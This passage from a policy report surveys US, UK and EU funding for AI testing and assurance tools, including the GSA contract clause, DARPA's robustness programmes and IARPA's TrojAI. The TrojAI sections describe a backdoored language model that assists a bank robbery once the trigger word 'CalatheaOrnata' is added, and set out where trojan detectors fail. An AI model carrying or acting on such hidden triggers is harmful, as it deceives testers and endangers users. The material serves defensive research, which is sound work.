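- wording for solicitations that tells sellers which documents to provide
- wording for the contract itself

Defence offices can adapt the templates to the context and risk of each purchase, which is sensible because a model that summarises meeting notes needs less scrutiny than one that advises on targets. But a firm that sells neutrality tests to defence contractors could have to produce slightly different evidence for dozens of offices. FIPS 140, by contrast, gave laboratories one published standard to prepare for.

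The Pentagon must get enough information to judge whether a model follows the principles, but Harper reports that the guidance makes allowance for sellers further from the original developer, who will usually have less to give. This may create a small market for tests. A reseller that can't get the developer's internal results could hire an assurance firm to question the model and report how it handles disputed political topics. Sellers' demand for these tests would depend on whether defence buyers gave the firm's report more weight than the developer's own statement.

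### What contractors objected to

Contractors complained mainly that the June draft put duties on companies that couldn't carry them out. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explained that the terms had to pass down the whole supply chain and would have reached developers and service providers with no direct government contract.

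This was a particular problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, describes Nvidia's objection that a publisher who never sees government data can't protect it. Nvidia warned that the rule would exclude such models from government contracts. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, objected that it would have been responsible for models it didn't control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide one.

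GSA accepted much of the first complaint. Subcontractors now have duties only if they handle government data, which is close to Nvidia's proposal that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA made a smaller concession to Palantir. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but it only has to make its best efforts to vet AI subcontractors.

The final clause also exempts fully open models from the foreign-control terms that contractors must pass on. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's architecture, weights, code and data for inspection. Open-weight models, whose developers publish only the weights, don't qualify. GSA in effect gives better terms to developers who allow outside inspection, though the terms concern a model's origins, not its performance.

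A second group of objections concerned the testing and disclosure terms. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members make a significant share of sales through GSA contracts, argued that companies running someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality or force the developer to reveal the model's intermediate steps. The coalition is right that an integrator can't extract records that a developer doesn't make available. GSA's final wording largely answers this objection, since it covers the steps a system records and allows best efforts where a capability is missing, but the duty is now weakest for products that make the least information available.

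The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed several of the June changes but asked for a phased start and a lighter compliance burden (PSC, 2026). ACT asked for a narrower scope and time to fix violations in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026). GovWin IQ had expected the documents and notices required by the March version to burden small businesses in particular (*GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). GSA made the final clause mandatory in its new solicitations three weeks after publishing it.

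If the cost of compliance paperwork drives small AI companies out of the federal market, the remaining sellers will be large developers and contractors that do most of their testing in-house and are the least likely to buy a start-up's assurance tool.

### What the other critics wanted

The advocacy groups worried most about what the government would test for. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two digital rights groups, joined others in a letter against the Unbiased AI Principles. GSA then removed the term from most of the clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, reacted with "Hallelujah" and said the change showed how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and in a contract (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

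Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing models for bias, which EFF considers a significant problem. But she objected that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and that an official could use the phrase to reject a company for political reasons. She wanted requirements that contractors and the educated public could understand. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter final text reduced the room for this kind of political pressure but did not eliminate it.

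Their objection also matters in practice for toolmakers. A company can test whether a chatbot quotes the right tax threshold because the threshold is published, but it can't build a reliable test for ideological content until somebody defines the term. That definition might change with the next administration, and a firm that had spent a year on the test could lose its market, so toolmakers have good reason to start with accuracy and record-keeping.

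GSA replied to both sides in general terms. A spokesperson said the agency was using the comments to cut duplicate compliance work, clarify definitions and make the clause easier for commercial companies to work with. The changes to the text mostly reduce sellers' duties.

The clause has weaknesses that neither group emphasised. Wiley's list of ways to show compliance includes no test by an outside laboratory. Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee that an agency will get a successor model to test. GSA could strengthen the clause without defining good behaviour for every chatbot. For example, it could require sellers to run the agency's chosen tests each month and report the scores, though the agency would still have to decide what score was good enough.

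### Is anyone buying tools yet?

By 5 December 2026, the clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks, which is too short a time to judge its effect on spending. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule in an update due on 6 November, so many sellers would have first encountered it only in November. Federal agencies also take months to write a solicitation and choose a supplier, so an agency that decided in October to buy a test suite would probably still be choosing one.

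The contractors' complaints show that they expect to spend money on compliance, but the complaints are weak evidence of demand for testing tools. A company can spend its compliance budget on lawyers, staff to review subcontractors and software for storing attestations without testing a model. Large developers that buy or build testing tools for federal work have no reason to publish the cost.

Better evidence would be agency solicitations for test suites and monitoring software that refer to the clause, and figures for how often agencies have used their right to test. GSA could easily publish those figures, along with the number of seven-day notices it receives. If a year passed with hundreds of contracts and almost no notices, the most likely explanation would be that sellers weren't looking for the problems they have to report.

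## What AI testing tools has US research money produced so far?

The US government has funded the development of AI testing tools since about 2018, through SBIR awards, DARPA, its intelligence counterpart IARPA, the Pentagon's AI office and NIST. This work has produced free software, collections of test models and evidence that AI is hard to test. Most of it concerns systems that recognise images or steer vehicles, because officials were worried about those when the projects began.

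Many projects that mention both AI and testing use AI to test something else, so it is easy to overstate spending on AI testing tools. The largest example is the AI Cyber Challenge, whose entrants used language models to look for flaws in ordinary software. In 2025, NIST also gave the firm X-wave Innovations $100,000 for software that uses machine learning to monitor metal parts during 3D printing.

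### Small business awards

X-wave's award came from a round in which NIST paid 18 firms a total of just over $1.8 million. Only two of the 18 proposed work on the safety of AI systems, and together they received about $206,000, or 11% of the money.

One firm, AIVault, got $99,916 to develop a kind of antivirus for generative models. It planned to remove hidden triggers (inputs that make a model misbehave) by altering a trained model's parameters without retraining it. This is more repair than testing, and it is very hard. AIVault had six months to work on a problem that IARPA's TrojAI programme, working with several university teams, did not solve. The other firm, ObjectSecurity, got $106,412 for a framework that would show which patterns in data influence a model's answers.

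Both projects ended on 31 January 2026, but the firms had to wait for the SBIR lapse to end before they could apply for up to $400,000 in Phase II money. ObjectSecurity was one of eight firms that shared nearly $3.2 million in NIST Phase II awards, according to MeriTalk. That money was almost certainly for an earlier project, because NIST must have made the awards before the lapse, when ObjectSecurity's AI project was still in Phase I.

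The Air Force paid Enabled Intelligence $74,895, just under the ceiling for its open topics, to adapt a commercial testing platform to military data. A typical test might show that a model detects 96% of the aircraft in satellite images, according to the project summary in Inknowvation's *Software platform for testing AI models in real-world defense environments*. The firm's platform would break that figure down by aircraft type, terrain and other conditions, and might show that the model fails on new Russian MiGs or in snow.

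The breakdown matters because a model with a good average score can still have a serious weakness. Suppose a test has 1,000 images of aircraft, 50 of them in snow. A model that finds 935 of the 950 other aircraft and 25 of the 50 in snow scores 96% overall, but its 50% miss rate in snow would matter to a buyer who planned to use it in Alaska.

Inknowvation lists no Phase II payment to Enabled Intelligence, so there is no sign that the Air Force later funded a prototype. The summary is the firm's own proposal and contains no results.

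The Army's award to Striveworks looks more promising. According to Intelligence Community News' *U.S. Army awards Striveworks SBIR Phase II* (2026), the company will build its model-testing service further into Army systems. The service compares models, searches for conditions in which they fail, and uses language models to help with the testing. Striveworks already has the military customer that most SBIR winners lack, because the Army's programme for new command systems uses its main platform. The Army chose Striveworks after a competition called xTechScalable AI 2, so the company had shown something before it got the money. Striveworks announced the award, without an amount, in January 2026. This was during the lapse, so the Army had presumably signed it before October.

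There must be other awards of this kind. The government's public database lets people filter SBIR awards by agency, phase and year but not by subject, so a complete count would require reading many project summaries. The three awards with known amounts total $281,000, less than a third of a typical Phase II award from the Defense Department.

### Image recognition and the Pentagon's test software

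DARPA spent far more on addressing a weakness of image recognition. An attacker can make a model misread an image by adding a faint noise pattern to it or by putting a specially designed sticker on an object. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, gave the example of a model mistaking a tank for a school bus. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) describes DARPA's response, a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD).

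Researchers had proposed dozens of defences before GARD, but these tended to stop only the attack their makers had in mind. DARPA's budget documents blamed this partly on weak testing. GARD therefore paid for tools to test defences as well as for the defences themselves, and DARPA (2021) released the tools to the public while the programme was still running. DARPA's *GARD* lists four:

- Armory, a testbed that runs attacks against a defended model in repeatable scenarios
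- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences
- APRICOT, a data set for studying whether printed patches fool object detectors in the real world
- a Google collection of "test dummies", which represent common approaches to defence and which people can use to practise evaluating one

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the programme was ending. Turek called its defences state of the art, but he didn't say how often they stop an attack. GARD's tools are easier to judge because anyone can download them. Unlike most research prototypes, some also found an institutional home when DARPA passed them to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon created in 2022 to speed up its use of AI.

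CDAO runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of software for testing AI across the Defense Department. The department wanted it because separate programmes had been writing their own testing tools, with little guarantee that these would work together or were mature enough to use (Kitware, *CDAO JATIC*). CDAO issued a challenge to software makers in November 2022, according to Intelligence Community News. By February 2024, CDAO's list of tools included Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library that checks how similar two data sets are, and a set of common formats that help the tools exchange data (CDAO, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, 2024).

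Kitware, an employee-owned software research company, makes two of the tools. Its Explainable AI Toolkit marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. For example, it can show an engineer that a model is labelling tanks by the trees behind them. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images as a particular sensor would, to test whether the model still works. The first began in a DARPA programme and the second in research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and Kitware has made both open source. CDAO gave Kitware $2.2 million for a further year of development and maintenance. This money was for the second phase of JATIC and was not an SBIR Phase II award.

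That money pays for unglamorous work that research grants usually leave out, and it is one of the Pentagon's better contributions to testing tools. It is less clear how many people use the tools. In *Pathway to AI Readiness*, CDAO refers military offices to JATIC for help with testing, but Kitware still described wider adoption as a goal.

The Pentagon has also tried to buy testing as a service. In February 2021 its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of CDAO, asked for bids to provide AI testing to the Defense Department and the rest of the government, with a ceiling of more than $249 million (Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021)). That ceiling is about 25 times GARD's last annual budget request, but it is only the most that offices may order, and a contract of this type doesn't oblige them to order anything. In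 2026 another part of the department, the Defense Intelligence Agency, was still asking companies what they could offer (*Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026)).

### Vehicles that steer themselves

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tried to get around the lack of specifications for neural networks by working on vehicles, which have some requirements that are easy to state. For example, an aircraft that taxis by camera should stay near the centre line of the runway and not hit anything.

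Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a toolkit called VerifAI and tried it on an experimental Boeing taxiing system that uses a neural network. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues report that they wrote a formal description of the runway scenarios the aircraft might meet. Software generated test cases from the description and ran them in a flight simulator, searching for cases in which the aircraft strayed. The researchers then worked out what the failures had in common and used this to retrain the network, which removed several of the failures and improved the system overall.

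The programme also paid for monitors that work while the vehicle is moving, to catch failures that such a search misses. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports tests on a small aircraft. When an obstacle appeared, the monitor detected it and steered the aircraft around it. When the researchers obscured the camera, the monitor stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue.

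Another team, from HRL Laboratories, worked on a military off-road vehicle that uses laser measurements to tell the ground from obstacles. The team calculated when the vehicle's neural network would be unsafe to use, confirmed those conditions in simulation, and added a monitor that measures how far the vehicle departs from its mathematical model. A third group tested an undersea vehicle that finished its inspection using much less time and energy, but this is better evidence that the autonomy works than that the assurance does.

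These results come from DARPA's own account of the first 18 months. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said at the time that important work remained before anyone could use the technology in the real world. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal* (2021) later made the tools public, and *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* mentions a plan to also release them through the Pentagon's AI centre.

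The programme's most durable product may be a yearly competition, which its researchers helped to establish, for software that proves narrow properties of neural networks. The competition gives toolmakers new problems and a public comparison of their tools. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) acknowledges funding from Assured Autonomy, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) acknowledges funding from a newer DARPA programme.

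DARPA's current programme for vehicles, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), focuses on attacking them. Researchers had fooled military AI, but mostly in laboratories where they controlled the data and could see inside the model, so nobody knew how well such attacks would work in a battle. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out a 24-month plan to create a standing red team that attacks autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. Each exercise lasts at least a week, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The attackers can combine stickers and other physical tricks with hacking and radio jamming.

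DARPA signed the first contracts in early 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026)), and Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, which republishes a federal notice. Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total $12.6 million and are likely to run into 2028, so it is too early for results. Much of what the red team finds may stay secret, because the vehicles could be in service within three years and militaries don't want to publish ways to fool them.

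### Hidden triggers and the TrojAI programme

TrojAI produced the most informative results of these projects. IARPA announced it in 2019 to deal with trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. An agency that downloads a model from the internet usually can't inspect its training data, so TrojAI's researchers tried to detect trojans in the finished model.

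The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes a researcher asking a poisoned language model for help with robbing a bank. The model refused, but it agreed when the researcher added the made-up word "CalatheaOrnata" to the end of the same request. A tester who didn't know the word could ask thousands of questions about crime without learning that anything was wrong.

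#### How the tests worked

NIST and other testing partners trained collections of models, some clean and some poisoned, in a series of rounds. Research teams wrote detectors that estimated how likely each model was to contain a trojan. They packaged their detectors and sent them to NIST, which ran them on final test models that the teams never saw and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, from April 2024, large language models.

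Weight analysis, one of two methods that did well, looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the detector had plenty of clean and poisoned examples to learn from. In a large model, the trojan's traces are too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably causes the bad behaviour. If it finds a suspiciously simple one, such as a small patch that makes the model label every picture a bullfrog, the model is probably poisoned. This takes much more computing, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew.

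#### What the scores hide

The rounds measured detectors mainly by the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. In the April 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0.

To qualify for that round, however, a poisoned model had to respond to its triggers more than 95% of the time. The testers later tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The scores varied a lot, and in the worst case the detector did about as well as guessing. The sample was small, and in an earlier round on question answering the typical loss was less than 0.05. The gap is still serious because an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. A trigger that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent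 attempts.

Detectors also came to rely on features specific to a particular round of testing. Many coped with changes in a model's architecture but were extremely sensitive to details of how the testers had trained it, such as the learning rate. A method that worked on images needed a lot of extra work to be useful on text. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, so it helped that IARPA had funded more than one approach.

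False alarms were a persistent problem. Models sometimes accidentally learn shortcuts, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted ones. A detector that flags one has found a real weakness but not an attack. False alarms also matter more in ordinary use than in a contest, because most models in ordinary use are presumably clean. If one public model in 1,000 contained a trojan, a detector that caught every trojan but wrongly flagged 2% of clean models would raise about 20 false alarms for each trojan it found, and somebody would have to investigate them all.

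Detectors that show people the trigger could make that work easier, but so far the results are patchy. A TrojAI group entered a competition in which software had to reconstruct 16 triggers hidden in one image classifier, and 100 people then tried to name each trigger from a list of eight. The group's entry had the second-best average. Of the 100 people, 92% recognised its reconstruction of a clownfish, but only 3% recognised the apple, which is worse than guessing.

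Reese and colleagues found no dependable way to remove a trojan without harming the model. The methods they tried reduce the danger, but nobody can be sure that a repaired model is clean. They also consider the older detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for the largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed word. The perfect scores of 2024 are consistent with these findings, because they came from much smaller models with simpler triggers.

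Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it runs, gave a more hopeful result. They detected active trojans in the 2024 round's language models with an average score of 0.935. The score was highest, at 0.998, when the bad behaviour came straight after the trigger, and fell to 0.865 when it could come at any later point. But the researchers, unlike a buyer, knew what had been planted and could train the probes on examples of it.

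The programme's manager told AFCEA, in *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, that TrojAI was already influencing related research before it ended. Reese and colleagues had hoped for more outside participation, but say that researchers around the world have used its models to develop new methods. The programme left no finished product that an agency could buy and run on any model, but its leaderboard showed fairly precisely where detectors stop working, which is useful to know before buying one.

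### NIST's hidden tests

TrojAI depended on test models that the competitors had never seen, and NIST now uses unseen data to test AI models themselves. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). The owner of a data set gives it to NIST with a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment, so the questions can't leak into training data. A hospital with private patient records, for example, could learn how well leading models handle them without publishing the records or running the tests itself.

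NIST plans to publish each model's name and scores, with measures of uncertainty. This is bolder than its approach to evaluating systems that generate and detect text, where it kept participants anonymous (NIST). A hidden test can still become too easy as models improve.

AITE is still very small. It started with three tests and the results of one model, according to NIST's road map (2026). The tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in video, and in the first tasks NIST tests models that handle both images and text. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but it has set no dates and says that growth depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. NIST warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* that scores on the current tests shouldn't be expected to carry over to new tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer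 with a weak model can stay away.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of NIST, works more directly on the most capable models. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed its five areas of work:

- helping AI spread through the US economy
- promoting American AI abroad
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

None of these mentions developing testing tools, though the Center can hardly compare American and Chinese models without testing them. Its budget is much smaller than its British counterpart's, so it can test some important models itself but can't do much to support a testing tool industry.

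### How much of this works on AI agents?

Very little of this work directly tests language-model agents. The table lists what each project tests and what an agency could use from it to check such an agent today.

| Project | What it mainly tests | What carries over to agents |
|---|---|---|
| GARD | Image models that face deceptive inputs | The practice of trying many attacks on each defence |
| JATIC (Kitware's tools) | Image models | Almost nothing |
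| Assured Autonomy | Vehicles that use neural networks | Monitors that stop a system when its inputs look wrong |
| SABER | Military ground vehicles and aircraft | Red teams that combine several kinds of attack |
| TrojAI | Finished models, from image classifiers to language models | Detectors for smaller language models |
| AITE | Models that handle images and text | Hidden test data, but no tests of agents yet |
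| Enabled Intelligence | Mainly object detection in images | Breaking scores down by condition |
| Striveworks | Models in Army systems | Possibly more, since it already uses language models for testing |

The delay had more to do with access to models than with slow management. TrojAI's teams needed full access to a language model's internal numbers, and they began work on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. The first round on such models came 14 months later. By January 2026, when the final report appeared, the field had moved on to reasoning models and agents, and Reese and colleagues list both among the subjects TrojAI didn't cover. They also list models with more than seven billion parameters, which excludes almost all the models agencies now buy from the big developers.

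Even if somebody scaled up the detectors, lack of access to model weights would limit their use. Weight analysis requires the weights, and trigger inversion is much easier with them. An agency can run such tools on an open-weight model that it downloads, but it needs the developer's agreement to run them on a commercial model that it reaches through the internet. Without that agreement, it would have to rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

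Monitors may carry over better to AI agents. The taxiing aircraft could stop without a diagnosis of the camera fault, and an agent could likewise pause and ask a person when it reads a suspicious web page. The hard part is deciding what counts as suspicious, because a page with a malicious instruction in it may look almost exactly like an ordinary page, while a blocked camera is easy to tell from a working one.

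None of these projects was meant to build software for reading the records of agents' steps that GSA's clause now requires sellers to provide. Inspect, the free testing harness, is British and did not come from any of them.

Some officials are now asking for something closer to what agents need. ExecutiveGov describes a federal call for proposals, called Mystic Depot, for a system to test newly released models against benchmarks based on particular government missions. Companies would have to break each mission into measurable tasks, write realistic scenarios, and use open models to set a fair baseline. The system would also have to test whether people and AI do better together than either alone, which none of the earlier programmes tried to measure.

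## How do the UK, the EU and Singapore pay for AI assurance tools?

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote Inspect, a free test harness, and released it in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use or change it. None of the American projects produced such a tool. An Inspect test consists of a set of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model works through them, and a scorer that marks the results. A small firm can write its own tasks and reuse the rest. It can also run an agent in a sealed-off environment, where mistakes do no damage.

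The UK government paid for Inspect through salaries, without a grant, prize or contract. Inspect makes it hard for a start-up to sell a basic harness, but it saves other toolmakers the cost of building one.

### British grants

The AI Security Institute also gives grants. It says its Challenge Fund offers researchers anywhere in the world up to £200,000 per project to work on open questions in AI safety and security. A larger fund, The Alignment Project, offers up to £1 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The Institute reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and produced 60 winners. They share about £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each.

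OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that money, about a fifth. This is less worrying than a developer paying for a test of its own model, but a researcher who hopes for another grant may still hesitate to embarrass a sponsor. Both funds provide push funding for research, and neither requires a product at the end.

Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, has run a competition closer to the needs of testers, *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*. The agency asks applicants for curated and annotated data for testing the most capable models, along with the licence and access route, and warns them that they may have only a 10% chance of success. Markets tend to undersupply test data that everyone can use, so the licence matters almost as much as the data.

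#### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

The most complete British results come from the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which DSIT launched in 2023 to find ways of dealing with bias in AI. Although it was called a challenge, it gave grants to teams chosen before they did the work. The Open University, one of the winners, reports that four of the 75 submissions received awards. The four winners shared a little over £465,000, and their projects ended in March 2025.

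Coefficient Systems was the only company to lead a winning bid. It worked with Bays Consulting and received £100,000, according to ACE (2024), a government unit that connects public bodies with technology suppliers. Bays had already worked on CV screening for ACE, which helped to prepare the bid.

DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) describes how the companies wrote eight CVs for each of four jobs, identical except for the names, and asked language models to rank them. They repeated this 200 times per job for each of nine models, for 7,200 rankings in total. An unbiased model should rank each CV first about 25 times in 200, though the count would usually vary between 16 and 34 by chance.

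The models showed racial and gender bias, but the direction of the bias depended on the job. One model favoured women for a human resources post and men for a software engineering post. The companies compared models by their average disparate impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by another's. Averaging can hide biases that run in opposite directions. If a model picks women 1.5 times as often as men for one job and two-thirds as often for another, the average ratio is 1.08, close to the 1 that indicates equal rates.

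Coefficient and Bays released their test as an open-source toolkit called Fairground, and plan to turn it into a subscription service for monitoring and auditing. The other three winners were further from a product:

- The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, made a tool that helps developers record and share information about fairness.
- King's College London found that a model for predicting cardiac arrest did worse on patients with short medical records, and redesigned the model.
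- The Open University wrote a framework for universities that use AI to predict which students need help.

DSIT (2025) also gave King's a separate three-month contract worth £37,040, without competition.

DSIT concludes that all four projects found some bias, which somewhat overstates the Turing team's results. The team tested FinBERT, a model that classifies the tone of financial news, and found no significant gap between its treatment of the Global North and the Global South. More strikingly, the team found that adding a very positive sentence or some large numbers could change the model's answer. A trader could exploit that weakness, but it isn't bias against a group of people.

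### The roadmap and its £11 million fund

The UK government's 2025 roadmap considered two schemes similar to the Common Criteria, one to certify the methods that assurance firms use and one to accredit the firms. The government judged the market too immature for either. Best practice is still changing, so a certificate might suggest agreement that doesn't exist, and small firms might not be able to afford one. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria as a warning, because approval took six months to a year on average and the cost put many firms off.

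The UK government decided to start with the people who do assurance work. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) announced the launch of a consortium in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT. In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. It will also map the information that assurance providers need from their clients, which may help toolmakers more than the code, since many can't get access to the systems they want to test.

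For tools, the roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. Most of the money seems to have gone to one laboratory. In January 2026, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) announced a four-year contract, starting in April 2026 and worth £10.5 million before tax, with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which looks after the UK's measurement standards. DSIT held no competition, and said in a second notice with the same title that there was no reasonable alternative supplier.

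NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund. If the whole contract comes out of the £11 million, it uses 95% of that money. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event on 10 November 2026, lists funding for other organisations among future opportunities. Small toolmakers have therefore probably received little or nothing from the fund so far.

There is a good argument for giving the money to a measurement laboratory, because a private firm has little reason to help customers judge all the tests on the market. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) points out that a buyer needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far those results apply elsewhere. NPL has dealt with all three in other kinds of measurement.

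The centre has started slowly. NPL did not ask for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first until September 2026, five months into the contract, with replies due by 9 October. The centre also has only about £2.6 million a year to do its own research, help companies validate products and coordinate the field.

### Research contracts with a customer attached

Britain copied the American SBIR programme with its Small Business Research Initiative, which Innovate UK now calls Contracts for Innovation. Like the original, it funds feasibility studies and then prototypes, and firms keep their intellectual property. But no law reserves a share of research budgets for it, so its size depends on how many departments want to use it.

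A newer scheme uses much the same idea with far more money. On 31 August 2026 the government opened the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme to British start-ups and other small and medium-sized companies. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) gives a range of £250,000 to £10 million per contract, with most expected to be worth £1 million to £3 million. The state body running the scheme dropped the usual minimums for turnover and cash reserves, and may pay in advance if a firm would otherwise run short of money. The budget grew from £100 million at launch to £180 million by December.

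One of the first four competitions is for AI assurance tools. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) calls it "agent security and resilience testing", and the National Cyber Security Centre is the partner. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, firms can propose a way, ideally automated, for an organisation's head of security to judge the risk of a particular agent in a particular setting. They can also propose monitoring and controls that make an agent safer to use.

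Agencies would need something close to this to use the agent records they get under GSA's clause. If the government split the original £100 million equally, the competition would get £25 million, more than twice the whole assurance fund, but the split may well be unequal. Officials prefer solutions that many organisations could adopt, such as those built on open-source software. This preference helps the public but may leave a firm with less to sell.

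The first contracts came three months after the launch, about half the time that SBIR agencies are allowed. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Arondite won £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap AI models, and Doubleword won £2 million to make models cheaper to run. Neither contract is for testing agents, but Arondite's work may increase the need for tests, because a new model may be less reliable than the one it replaces. A second round of the scheme opens on 7 December (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*).

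The scheme pays for development and trials before wider use. A firm that proves its agent monitor works will still need a department with a budget to buy it, so the gap between development funding and sales is smaller here but remains.

### The European Union

#### Pre-commercial procurement

In 2007, the European Commission set out a method called pre-commercial procurement. Public buyers pay several companies to work on the same problem at once, and drop some at each stage.

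Suppose a group of hospitals wants software that warns them when a diagnostic AI becomes less accurate. The hospitals describe the problem without choosing a technology, and invite bids. The winners each write a design. The hospitals compare the designs and pay the best few firms to build prototypes, then test those prototypes and pay the best of them to try a small number of finished products on real wards. At least two firms should reach the last stage, so that the hospitals don't end up dependent on one supplier. The costs might look like this:

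| Stage | Firms | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | €50,000 | €300,000 |
| Prototype | 3 | €200,000 | €600,000 |
| Trial on the wards | 2 | €300,000 | €600,000 |

The hospitals would spend €1.5 million, compared with €550,000 for taking a single firm through all three stages. The extra €950,000 would reduce the risk of ending up without a working product. If each product in the final trial independently had a 50% chance of working, two products would give the hospitals a 75% chance of at least one success. The hospitals could also compare rival tools on the same wards.

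Companies keep ownership of what they develop, and the buyers get the right to use it. In return, the companies charge less than they would if the buyers owned the work outright.

The main weakness is that the contract covers only research and development. To buy the software in quantity, the hospitals must hold a separate competition, which a firm that took no part in the earlier work can win. Under SBIR, an agency can buy directly from the company that did the research. EU law also offers a separate procedure, the innovation partnership, which combines development and purchase in one contract.

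#### Test sites and the AI Office

The EU and its member states have also put more than €220 million into four networks of testing and experimentation facilities, which started work in 2023 and cover farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. A company that has built a weeding robot, for example, can try it in real fields with expert help, and small companies can pay less. The money subsidises companies that need their products tested, and it helps the makers of assurance tools only indirectly, when a facility needs new equipment or methods.

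In 2025 the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the largest models under the EU's AI Act, invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in six parts. Five each covered one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth was for an interface for evaluating AI agents.

The amount is small, but the European Commission has an unusual power as a customer. Since August 2026 it has been able to require a developer to give it access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, and it can appoint outside experts to do the work. Unlike METR and most other evaluators, these experts don't depend on the developer's goodwill for access.

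#### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act creates demand for assurance tools because it applies to anyone who sells covered systems in the EU, whether or not the buyer is a government. The timing of that demand has been hard to predict.

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, also calls for outside evaluators in most cases. Only a handful of companies make such models, and they do much of their testing in-house, so the rules create intense but narrow demand for assurance tools.

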